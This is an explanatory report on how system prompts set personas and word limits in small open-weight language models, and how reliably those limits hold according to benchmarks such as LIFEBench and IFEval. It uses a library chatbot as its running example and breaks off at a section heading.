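# Length Limits and Personas in System Prompts for Small Open-Weight Language Models: How They Work and How Reliably They Hold

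## System prompts, small open-weight models and length limits

A system prompt is text that the operator of a language model places before a conversation to set the model's role and rules. The user usually doesn't see it. Operators often use it to set a persona (a character, role or tone for the model to adopt) and a length limit (an instruction about how long a reply may be). For example, a public library might put a chatbot on its reading-room terminals with the prompt "You are Mira, a friendly library assistant. Answer in the user's language in at most 50 words."

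The library could rent a large model from a company over the internet, or it could run a small open-weight model. An open-weight model is a language model whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and use. "Small" has no official definition, but it can reasonably mean up to about 10 billion weights, also called parameters. Google's Gemma 4 family has two models in that range, E2B and E4B, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family has versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

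Small models are weaker than large ones, and the reasons for choosing them are mostly practical. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the weights of E2B take up 4.6 GB of memory, or 0.8 GB after quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision), against 64 GB for the largest Gemma 4 model before quantization. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, describes the two small models running completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card. A library that runs its own model pays no fee per question. It also keeps its readers' questions in the building, which protects the privacy that librarians tend to care about, and its chatbot still works when the internet connection fails.

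### Tokens and the end of a reply

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen's software, for example, splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", according to the documentation page *Key Concepts*. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens for the Gemini models, which share Gemma 4's tokenizer. At that rate, Mira's 50 words come to about 63 to 83 tokens in English. The ratio varies by language, and Qwen's estimate is three to four characters per token for English and fewer than two for Chinese.

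The model produces a reply one token at a time. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $u$ for the user's message and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the reply. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

$$p(t_i \mid s, u, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop, as Hugging Face's *Text generation* explains, ends in one of two ways: the model produces a special end token, or the text reaches a length that someone set beforehand. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open-weight models and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running them.)

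A model predicts the end token the same way it predicts any other token, and no part of the loop plans a 50-word reply in advance. A reply stays under 50 words when the model produces the end token early enough, and the system prompt can only make this more likely by shifting the probabilities. This does not establish how well a model keeps track of its own word count.

After its initial training on a huge body of text, a language model often doesn't answer questions. This "base" model continues whatever text it is given, and a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations in which good replies follow requests. It also changes how the model ends its output. Google DeepMind notes that the base versions of Gemma 4 finish with an end-of-text token, while the instruction-tuned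 versions finish with an end-of-turn token. The tendency to answer and then stop comes largely from instruction tuning, as does the tendency to follow a system prompt.

### How the system prompt joins the conversation

An application usually stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. The model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, and the chat template is the fixed format for turning the list into that sequence.

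Suppose a reader asks Mira for a book on beekeeping. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lays out a sequence that begins with a marker that opens a turn, the word "system", Mira's two sentences of instructions, and a marker that closes the turn. The reader's question follows in the same wrapping, with the word "user" in place of "system". The sequence ends with another opening marker and the word "model", and the model continues from there to produce Mira's reply. When the reader asks a second question, the software builds the whole sequence again with the first question and answer in the middle. Mira's instructions stay at the top, so the text between them and the newest question grows with every turn.

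Templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two chatbots built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that mark the user's messages quite differently. According to that document, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Leaving off the final marker, which opens the model's reply, can make a model continue the user's message instead of answering it. Most operators never handle templates because common software applies them automatically, but when a small model seems to ignore its system prompt altogether, the template is a sensible first thing to check.

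Some model families gained a system role only recently. Gemma 3 and its predecessors had only two roles, user and model. For those versions, Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers to put their instructions in the first user message, and its example places "Only reply like a pirate." directly above the user's question. Gemma 4 introduced native support for a system role, according to Google DeepMind's model card, the information page that accompanies the download.

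In Mira's case, Gemma 3 receives the library's instructions and the reader's first question in the same turn, with no marker between them. Gemma 4 receives them with a marker in between, which should help if they conflict. How much the marker helps depends on what the model learned in training about text that follows the word "system".

### What a system prompt changes inside the model

The system prompt is more text for the model to condition on, the $s$ in the formula above. Its influence on the reply can be large or slight, and nothing checks whether the reply follows the prompt.

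In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tried to measure that influence directly. They ran 100 questions through each of 17 instruction-tuned open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, first with no system prompt and then with each of 20 different ones. These models process text in a stack of layers. The researchers compared each layer's internal activity with and without the prompt, using a similarity score from 0 to 1, and counted a layer as altered when the score fell below 0.95.

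Across the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, persona prompts altered about 50% of layers on average, prompts about output format about 45%, and near-empty prompts about 5%. The share varied much more between models, from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B when averaged over all 20 prompts. A simple classifier could still identify the category of prompt from the activity of any single layer, with a mean accuracy of 97.8% compared with 21% for guessing, so the prompt left a detectable trace throughout the model even where it changed very little of the processing.

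This is mildly encouraging for Mira, whose prompt combines a persona with some rules about the form of the answer. It is weaker evidence that a model will obey those rules. Usama and Chang found that models with more altered layers also gave outputs that varied more between system prompts (a rank correlation of 0.76), but a reply can change a great deal under Mira's prompt and still run to 80 words. Their similarity measure also covers only one pass over the prompt and the question, while a length limit has to keep working as the model writes the reply. They leave that stage to future work.

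### Length limits and token caps

Generation can also end at a token cap, which operators easily confuse with a length limit. A token cap is a software setting, called `max_new_tokens` in Transformers, that stops generation after a set number of tokens, even mid-sentence. It always holds, whereas a length limit in the system prompt depends on the model complying. However, the model gets no information about the cap and does not shorten its answer to fit. In one of Hugging Face's samples, a model answering as a pirate explains how a cat changes a light bulb and is cut off at 50 tokens, after the words "Then, with".

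The cap is also measured in tokens, while Mira's limit is in words. Fifty tokens is roughly 30 to 40 English words, so a 50-token cap would cut off some replies that are within Mira's limit. A cap that never cuts off a compliant reply has to be clearly above 83 tokens, which also lets through many replies of 55 or 60 words. The cap can therefore stop runaway output but can't enforce the 50-word rule.

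Transformers stops after 20 new tokens unless the operator or the model's own settings specify another limit, which can make a model look brief for reasons unrelated to its prompt. Some small models also write out hidden reasoning before they reply. According to Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B, that model does so by default, and the reasoning uses up the same allowance of tokens. The card's sample request for this mode sets a cap of 81,920 tokens, but a shorter code sample on the same page sets 40. With reasoning switched on, 40 tokens would probably run out before the answer began. Mira's limit applies only to the visible answer, so anyone counting words has to remove the reasoning first.

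The wording of the limit also determines which replies comply. "At most 50 words" is an upper bound, so even a one-word reply passes. Under "exactly 50 words", a 49-word reply fails. "Be brief" sets no number, so nobody can say whether a 70-word reply satisfies it without first choosing a threshold.

These instructions call for different abilities. A model whose answers about opening hours tend to run to 30 words will stay within a 50-word limit nearly every time without tracking length at all, but it has to track length to hit an exact target. A poor score on exact lengths is therefore weak evidence that a model will break Mira's rule, and keeping to an upper bound is weak evidence that it can count. With "be brief", one can only measure how much shorter the replies become.

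### What a program can check and what needs a judge

Researchers who test instruction following divide rules by how they are checked. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of test conversations, separates constraints that a short program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword, from instructions about tone, audience or character. The second group is checked by a judge model, a language model that reads the reply and answers a yes-or-no question about it.

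Mira's prompt contains both kinds. The 50-word limit is a verifiable constraint, since a program can count the words and get the same result every time. Someone still has to decide whether "self-service" is one word or two, and splitting at spaces fails for languages that don't put spaces between words. "In the user's language" is nearly as easy to check. Language-identification software handles a full sentence well, but it can fail when a reader types only "ok" or includes an English book title in a Spanish question.

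A human or machine has to judge whether a reply is "friendly" and whether it fits the role of "library assistant". The prompt is vague about the role. It gives Mira a job but forbids nothing, so two careful judges could disagree about whether the model breaks its role by helping a reader with a tax form. A program can search for the word "Mira", but this is useful only when a reader asks who is speaking, because a good reply about beekeeping has no reason to contain the name.

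Xu and colleagues had three judge models score the same replies. Switching judges changed a tested model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the tested models. If the same holds for prompts, a library can fairly compare two drafts of Mira's persona using one judge, but it shouldn't put much weight on a score such as "92% friendly" on its own.

A compliance rate, the share of replies that satisfy a stated rule, also depends on whether one counts a single rule or the whole prompt. Xu and colleagues pass a reply only if it satisfies every constraint. With $v = 1$ for a rule kept and $v = 0$ for a rule broken, Mira's reply would pass when

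$$v_{\text{length}} \times v_{\text{language}} \times v_{\text{persona}} = 1.$$

If each of the three held in 90% of replies, and the failures were independent, the whole prompt would hold in only 73%.

### Where the evidence falls short

In Mira's case, a small model's system prompt sets one modest upper limit on response length, which applies throughout a fairly long conversation. Published tests rarely match all of these conditions.

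Many benchmarks put the rule in a user message. In *ComplexIF*, none of the 1,245 tasks in the program-checked part has a system prompt, while 529 of the 1,471 tasks in the other part do. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found no standard correction for the difference in placement. He gave five models the same block of rules, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. With 160 rules, two models did better with one placement, two did better with the other, and the fifth did equally well with both. His prompts had at least ten rules, far more than Mira's, and the two open-weight models he tested had 27 and 35 billion parameters, well outside the small range. Even the direction of the effect is therefore uncertain for a model of Mira's size.

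Existing tests are also weak on long conversations. The introduction to *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, describes them as single-turn or short. Xu and colleagues use conversations of four to ten user turns in the program-checked part of their test, and they include Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. But they score only the final reply, and a stronger model wrote the assistant's earlier turns in advance, so a small model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In the library it does. If Mira's third answer runs to 90 words, the model has those 90 words in its input when it produces the fourth.

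## Wording a length limit the model can keep

To produce the end token at about the right point, a model needs to represent how long the reply is so far and how long it should be. Researchers have found traces of both inside language models.

### What the model tracks as it writes

The reply's current length is the easier of the two to find. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models shorten single sentences and saved the internal activity for each output token. They then trained a probe, a small separate neural network, to predict from that activity how many tokens the model had already produced.

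The probe did best on the output of the second layer's attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its R² there reached 0.96 to 0.99 for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The models ran at 4-bit precision, and the results at higher precision were mostly similar.

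This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a language model has to represent the order of its tokens for many reasons, and a probe could recover a position that plays no part in when the reply stops. Moon and colleagues therefore also changed the activity while the model was writing. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, they picked the ten units (out of 5,120 in that layer's attention output) that best predicted length and multiplied their values. In one example, the unaltered model cut a 22-word sentence to 7 words. Multiplying the units by 10 gave 6 words, and multiplying them by −10 gave 19. Doing the same to the ten least predictive units changed nothing. In newer models, which use a memory-saving variant of attention, the method didn't work until the researchers had fine-tuned the models on the task, so the best evidence that these units control length comes from an older design.

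The model also has to keep track of the target length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." They paired prompts that differed only in the number, such as 8 and 12, and kept the pairs where the model began both sentences with the same words. They then copied the internal activity at the token "-word" from the 8-word run into the 12-word run. If the model stores the target at that token, it should be ready to write "telescope" as the eighth word of the 12-word run.

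The swap had an effect as long as Dunefsky and colleagues copied the activity somewhere between roughly layer 4 and layer 18. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, which suggests that the later tokens have already picked up the target. Each layer's attention consists of many heads working in parallel, and in layer 18 only three of them drew noticeably on the "-word" token. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. Their combined output rises smoothly as the sentence approaches the target, so the researchers call them countdown heads.

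With this mechanism, the model hit almost every target below 11 words exactly. Its errors grew slowly for longer targets, and at 24 words the median error was still under 4 words. Four words is a sixth of 24, and a sixth of Mira's 50 words would be about 8. This is a rough extrapolation from a model that wrote one sentence at a time and was at least seven times larger than the models this report covers.

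The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a number. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would end at about the same point. The heads also arrange length information in the same way as a line-breaking mechanism that earlier research found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A mechanism found in two unrelated models may well exist in small ones too, but Dunefsky and colleagues didn't check. If it does, sample answers in a system prompt probably convey a length even if the operator doesn't intend it, so they should stay within the limit.

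### Scoring a missed length

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of stated lengths. It combines 360 tasks with three kinds of limit (exactly, at most, at least) and ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, and tests 26 models on the resulting 10,800 items. The tasks include open questions, such as how to use the programming tool Git, as well as summaries of very long documents, reasoning problems and stories. Half are in English and half in Chinese, where the limit counts characters. The limit comes in the user's message, straight after the task.

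Zhang and colleagues measure a miss by its length deviation,

$$LD = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{limit}}}{L_{\text{limit}}},$$

which is 0 for a perfect hit, 0.3 for a reply 30% too long and −0.3 for one 30% too short. Averaging deviations can mislead, because a reply that is much too long and one that is much too short cancel out. So they convert each deviation into a score from 0 to 100. For an exact target the score is

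$$LS = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5 \cdot LD} & \text{if } LD < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2 \cdot LD} & \text{if } LD \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the library had asked Mira for exactly 50 words. A 65-word reply has a deviation of 0.3 and scores $100\,e^{-0.6}$, or about 55. A 35-word reply is also off by 15 words but scores $100\,e^{-1.5}$, or about 22. Zhang and colleagues penalize short replies more because a user can trim a long text but can't easily supply missing content.

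For a chatbot with limited screen space, that is backwards. The "at most" version of the score fits better because it gives 100 to every reply at or under the limit and takes points off longer ones as before. Under "at most 50 words", the 35-word reply scores 100 and the 65-word reply still scores 55.

### Small models at short limits

The four ordinary chat models in LIFEBench with fewer than 10 billion parameters all appear to do poorly on exact length targets and much better on upper bounds.

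| Model | Exactly, all lengths | At most, all lengths | At most 16 | At most 32 | At most 64 | At most 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 35.2 | 95.9 | 85.0 | 93.7 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.7 | 85.9 | 53.1 | 68.9 | 81.8 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 52.8 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 71.0 |

*Mean length scores from Zhang and colleagues, English and Chinese together.*

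The two "all lengths" columns make upper bounds look easier to keep than they are at short limits, because they average over ten lengths and a model can satisfy "at most 8,192 words" by answering normally. All four models score above 97 at limits of 2,048 words or more. Only the 32- and 64-word columns matter for Mira, and the models differ greatly there. An operator who chose a model by its exact score would have picked the wrong one, because Llama-3.1-8B has the best exact score of the four and the worst upper-bound score.

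When asked for exactly 64 words in English, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 31% too few on average, or roughly 44 words. Writing too little gave it a low exact-length score at that length (22.3), but the same tendency would help it stay within an upper limit.

A score is also not a compliance rate, though one can get some information about compliance out of it. Let $c$ be the share of replies that keep an upper limit and $v$ the average score of those that break it. The mean score is then

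$$S = 100c + (1 - c)\,v.$$

Since $v$ can't be negative, the compliance rate can't exceed the score. Llama-3.1-8B therefore kept to a 64-word limit at most 63.8% of the time, and to a 32-word limit at most 59.8% of the time. There is no equally simple lower bound, because a model could go one word over a 64-word limit in every reply and still score 97.

A score very close to 100, however, leaves little room for violations. Each length has 360 items, and a reply that breaks the 64-word limit loses at least 3 points. Qwen2.5-7B's mean at 64 words rounds to 100.0, so at most five of its replies broke the limit, and its compliance rate is above 98%. By the same reasoning, its score of 99.3 at 32 words means a compliance rate of at least 87%.

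These are encouraging numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the tasks were mostly harder than Mira's. Few library questions require summarizing a 10,000-word report in 64 words, and summaries were the weakest task at short lengths. The low scores may also understate how well the models would do in an English-speaking library, because they include the Chinese items, on which Llama-3.1-8B overshot exact targets badly. However, each item was a single exchange with one rule right beside the task, while Mira's rule sits in a system prompt next to two others. All four models are also old, and a newer Qwen or Llama may behave differently. Two models of about the same size can differ by more than 35 points on the same short limit, so it is worth testing the one you plan to use.

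### A stated cap also acts as a target

Newer evidence on upper bounds comes from *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026), a study of which arguments models emphasize on contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. To see what the models would drop when space was tight, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked 28 such questions with caps of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and with no cap, five times each.

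All eight models averaged below every cap. With a 50-word cap, average reply length ranged from 36 words (Grok 4) to 49 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), and Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 41. These averages don't show how many replies went over the limit. For example, three replies of 46, 49 and 52 words average 49, but one of them is too long. Gemma's lower average is more reassuring than Claude's, but it doesn't give a compliance rate without data on how much reply lengths varied.

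Every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much under a 1,000-word cap as with no cap. Gemma 4 31B, for example, went from 317 words to 442. A cap far above the natural length of an answer seems to work partly as a suggestion about how much to write.

This could matter for Mira. A reader who asks when the library closes needs perhaps eight words, but "at most 50 words" might lengthen the answer with a sentence about the café and another wishing the reader a pleasant visit. Nobody has shown that this happens at 50 words, since Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's questions all invited much longer answers. If it does, a natural remedy is to add "briefly" to the numerical limit.

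None of the eight models is small. The closest match is Gemma 4 31B, which belongs to the same family as E2B and E4B. Its result makes it plausible that those smaller versions also aim below a cap, but this is uncertain because small models from different families behave quite differently under the same wording in the LIFEBench table.

### The words around the number

The rest of the prompt can also affect whether a model follows a length rule. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked nine models to explain eight concepts, such as photosynthesis and impressionism, in exactly 35 words. The target stayed fixed while the prompt's length varied from about 2 to about 135 words. Three judge models scored each reply for length and accuracy.

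Scores for length followed a U-shape, averaging 8.1 out of 10 with the shortest prompts, 6.5 with prompts of about 27 words and 8.0 with the longest. The dip appeared in 70 of the 72 combinations of model and concept. According to Baxi, a medium-length prompt contains enough material to trigger a full explanation but only a brief mention of the length rule, whereas in a long prompt the rule is explicit and repeated.

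Baxi recommends avoiding prompts of 20 to 35 words. Mira's prompt has 17, so a library that added a sentence about opening hours would push it into that range. I wouldn't rewrite a prompt because of this recommendation, though.

A two-word prompt can't contain the instruction "exactly 35 words", so the left side of the U-shaped curve can only show how briefly models answer without a limit. Longer prompts also included more background material, which makes it hard to tell whether the prompt's length or the added material mattered.

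In a second, more useful experiment, Baxi took the 27-word prompts and removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" responses. The models' average scores for length, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08–0.29 to 0.95–1.00. GPT-5's explanation of impressionism, for example, shrank from 149 words to 24.

The size of this effect is doubtful. The low starting scores don't fit the average of 6.5 out of 10 that Baxi reports for the same prompts, and his text and tables list different models. He also calls the 24-word reply nearly perfect, although his scoring guide would give it 4 or 5 out of 10 for missing an exact target by 11 words. The smallest model in his tables, phi-4, has 14 billion parameters. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since a prompt that asks for a comprehensive answer in 35 words contradicts itself. Many operators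 start from a template that opens with "You are a helpful assistant who gives detailed answers", and they lose nothing by deleting the last four words.

### Counting in the output

Models are bad at counting their own words, so adding "count your words before you answer" to the prompt is not a reliable way to enforce a limit. Zhang and colleagues asked models to state the word count at the end of each text, for targets of 128 words and up. The stated counts were consistently closer to the requested length than the real counts were. GLM-4-9B repeated the number in the instruction even when its text was a different length, so its stated count could not be used to check the real one.

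Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, showed 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked how long each was. Average accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words and below 20% for ten. They asked "How many tokens are in the sentence above?" but counted the number of words as the correct answer, so the wording may have caused some of the failures. Even so, a model that can write a ten-word sentence on request can't necessarily count the words in one.

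Xie and Lee's solution is to put the count into the text itself. Their method, CAPEL, adds a page of rules to the prompt telling the model to write a numbered marker before each word, counting down to zero. A five-word answer from Mira would look like this:

`<5>We <4>open <3>at <2>nine <1>tomorrow. <0>`

Software strips out the markers before the reader sees the reply. The model no longer has to keep a running total, because the previous marker is in its input and the next one is always one lower.

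Xie and Lee used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to compare the markers with a plain request for an exact length. The table shows how often the models hit the target exactly and their average miss as a percentage of the target.

| Test | Model | Exact hits, plain | Exact hits, markers | Average miss, plain | Average miss, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, 1 to 1,000 words | Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 49.7% | 108% | 31% |
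| | Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 162% | 7% |
| Chat questions | Qwen3-4B | 4.0% | 51.4% | 17% | 23% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 40.6% | 16% | 193% |
| LIFEBench, exact targets | Qwen3-4B | 1.7% | 34.5% | 23% | 57% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 2.4% | 42.6% | 27% | 17% |

*Results from Xie and Lee; the free-text rows are for English.*

Exact hits rise steeply in all six rows, but the average miss gets larger in three of them. On the chat questions, Qwen3-8B missed by an average of 464 words with markers and 23 without. A few runaway replies probably account for most of the larger average, since the model still hit the target exactly in four replies out of ten. Xie and Lee report its exact-hit rate on this test as 79.8% in their text but 40.6% in their table, so the lower number is safer to plan on.

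The markers' effect on quality is mixed. A judge model rated both small models' chat answers somewhat higher with markers than without. On news summaries, however, their overlap with human-written summaries fell by more than a quarter (from 0.174 to 0.122 for Qwen3-4B on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of shared wording). GPT-4.1's score on the chat questions fell from 4.84 to 4.06. It rose to 5.33 when Xie and Lee had the model write a free draft first and then redo it with markers, which requires generating the answer twice. They report that variant only for GPT-4.1.

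A more basic problem for Mira is that CAPEL produces exactly the requested number of words, so even "When do you close?" would get a 50-word answer. The markers also use several tokens each, so a 50-word reply would probably need three or four times as many tokens as usual. A small model on a cheap computer would take that much longer, and a token cap set for ordinary replies would cut the reply off partway. CAPEL makes more sense for text that has to fill a fixed space, such as a caption or a blurb for a new book, where software can check the result and try again.

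*Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) has the model count its words in a separate draft. The model lists the words in a numbered column, one per line, and then rewrites the same words as a paragraph between two tags. Only the paragraph goes to the user. A second version replaces the column with an outline, a draft and a careful count. The paper tests both versions on six larger models, which had to summarize Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders at lengths from 20 to 5,000 words.

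Four of the six models improved on summaries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with its average miss falling from 14.1% of the target to 8.8%. When Akinfaderin and colleagues tested stories instead, five of the six models did worse than with a plain request.

They also ran the summary test on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the average miss barely changed, from 28.1% without planning to 28.0% with it. The misses varied far more with planning (a standard deviation of 64 percentage points, compared with 17), so some were much larger than the average. Replies also took 1.57 times as long. Counting in a draft apparently doesn't make a small model better at counting if it is poor at it to begin with, so an operator can skip this method unless a test on their own model shows that it helps.

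### Words, sentences, characters or "be brief"

For most small chatbots, a maximum word count is the best default. It has the most evidence behind it, a program can check it, and at least one 7-billion-parameter model nearly always kept to such limits for replies about as long as Mira's. The phrase "at most" is worth including because "Answer in 50 words" could mean a target or a maximum, and small models are much worse at hitting targets.

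If the terminal's screen holds only 50 words, the prompt should ask for fewer. With "at most 40 words", a reply can overshoot by a quarter and still fit. None of these studies tested such a margin on a small model, but it should help because models that miss a short limit often miss it by some fraction of its length. The lower limit will make some answers leave out a detail that would have fit. If 50 words is only a preference, the margin is unnecessary.

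With a sentence limit, such as "at most two sentences", the model has to keep track of a much smaller number, and each full stop marks the count in the text. That should suit a small model, although none of the studies above tested it. But sentences can be any length, so two sentences of 40 words each would satisfy the rule and still overflow Mira's screen. Checking the limit is also slightly harder than it looks, because a simple program will count "We close at 5 p.m. on Fridays" as more than one sentence. Sentence limits work best when the aim is a conversational tone and an extra ten words don't matter.

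Prompts should limit length in words rather than characters, because a model processes text as tokens and has no direct access to individual letters. If a display or text message has a character limit, the software should enforce it, and the prompt should set a word limit that leaves some room. English words average about six characters, including the space, so 280 characters hold around 45 words, and a prompt might ask for at most 35.

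"Be brief" has the opposite problem. It's easy to follow, but it leaves the length to the model's habits, which can differ widely between models. Moon and colleagues found a small hint that numbers help, especially when the prompt describes the length more fully. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the single unit that best tracked length had an R² of 0.11 when the prompt gave no length and 0.14 when it gave the number of tokens to remove. When the prompt also gave the length of the original sentence and the number of tokens to keep, the best unit reached 0.38. However, that was a summarizing task with a known starting length, which a library chatbot doesn't have.

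A vague request like "briefly" is still useful next to a number, because the number sets only the maximum and "briefly" asks for a shorter answer where one will do. For Mira, that suggests changing the second sentence of the prompt to "Answer briefly in the user's language, in at most 50 words" and comparing the two versions on a few dozen real questions, including some that need only a one-line answer.

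## Choosing a model, its size and its compression

Good wording can't make up for a model that is bad at following rules, and LIFEBench found large differences between models of similar size. Few other benchmarks include results for limits as short as Mira's, so an operator comparing small models usually has to start with more general instruction-following scores.

### What an IFEval score means

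The most widely reported score for instruction following comes from IFEval, a benchmark that Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with up to three rules that a program can check. The rules come from 25 templates, which cover length (such as a maximum number of sentences), keywords, letter case and format, among other things. The rules are in the user's message, so a good score doesn't show that a model will obey its system prompt.

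"IFEval score" can also refer to four different numbers. At the prompt level, a reply passes only if it keeps every rule in its prompt, while the instruction level counts each rule separately. Strict scoring checks the reply as it stands. Loose scoring also accepts a reply that passes once the program has removed its first or last line or some formatting marks. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, reports all four for a single run of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full precision:

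| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt level | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| Instruction level | 81.1 | 83.8 |

A company could therefore truthfully advertise this model with a score of either 74 or 84. The strict prompt-level score is the most relevant to Mira because a reader sees the whole reply. If the reply opens with "Of course! Here is some information about our opening hours:", loose scoring may ignore that line, but the line still uses ten of Mira's 50 words.

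The overall IFEval score, which is all that most model makers publish, can also hide a weakness in following length rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores by type of rule for a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model scored 81.1 overall and 94.2 on format rules, but only 68.6 on length rules, the lowest of the four groups listed.

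Length scores improve with training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a program checked each reply and rewarded the model for following the rules. Its length score rose to 89.3, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They also noticed that models trained this way tend to put the rule ahead of the task. A model can therefore have a very high IFEval score and still give replies that fit the limit but don't help the reader much.

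The same study suggests that a model can learn a rule for some numbers better than for others. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on one range of numbers and tested it on another, such as training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training had included the tested range. A model trained mostly on 300-word limits may similarly be less reliable at 50 words.

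### Unfamiliar rules

IFEval's 25 templates have been public since 2023, and some developers build training data from them. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench to test how well models follow rules they weren't trained on. It has 58 new kinds of rule and 300 prompts. One rule requires two statements for every question in the reply. The underlying requests come from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

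The final version of Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar rules, learning those particular rules instead of a general ability to follow instructions.

The gap between the two scores is an imperfect measure of overfitting because the researchers deliberately chose challenging rules for IFBench. Even a model that had never seen either benchmark would probably do worse at keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions than at avoiding capital letters. The researchers' training experiments are better evidence of overfitting, because adding more of IFEval's own templates to the training data raised IFEval scores but made much less difference to IFBench scores.

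A maximum word count is a very familiar kind of rule, so IFEval is probably the better guide to how well a model will keep to Mira's length limit. If the library adds a rule of its own, such as "put the shelf number in brackets after each title", IFBench becomes more relevant.

### Scores of current small models

Model makers published all the scores in this table. Qwen tested its two Qwen3.5 models, and the other five rows come from Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5*, which announces a family of models for phones and laptops.

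| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 64.5 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8 | 59.2 | Qwen |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 86.2 | 47.3 | Liquid AI |
| Granite-4.0-1b | 79.6 | 21.0 | Liquid AI |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 73.7 | 21.3 | Liquid AI |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.3 | 20.5 | Liquid AI |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 15.9 | Liquid AI |

Neither company says which of the four IFEval scores it used, and Liquid AI doesn't explain how it scored its competitors' models. Comparing scores within one company's rows is safer than comparing them across the two companies, although each company had an obvious interest in the result.

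Granite-4.0-1b beats Gemma 3 1B by 16 points on IFEval but by only half a point on IFBench. An operator who looked only at IFEval would expect Granite to be much better at following a new house rule, and the IFBench scores don't support that.

IFEval also no longer separates the better models. Qwen's table includes four larger models, the biggest with about 120 billion parameters, and all six score between 88.2 and 91.5 on IFEval but between 51.5 and 69.0 on IFBench. Qwen3.5-4B scores 59.2 on IFBench, while an older Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scores 51.5, so a recent small model can be a better choice than an older large one.

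Models with similar names can differ too. LFM2.5-VL-1.6B, a version of Liquid AI's model that also accepts images, scores 71.9 on IFEval and 30.3 on IFBench, well below the text-only version. A library that doesn't need image input has a good reason to choose the text-only model.

All these tests use fairly short exchanges. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Qwen reports 49.0 for the 4B model and 54.5 for the 9B. These scores aren't directly comparable with IFEval's because the tasks and scoring differ, but they are a reason not to assume that 90% compliance in a first answer will last into later turns.

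Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, provides some independent evidence in *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). In March 2026, the 9B model scored 32 points on the company's combined index of abilities, about twice as many as the nearest competitor under 10 billion parameters. Newer models may have overtaken it since. The 4B model got only 12.8% of the answers right on the company's test of factual knowledge, so Mira would need the library's opening hours and catalogue in its input, however well it follows instructions.

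### Thinking before answering

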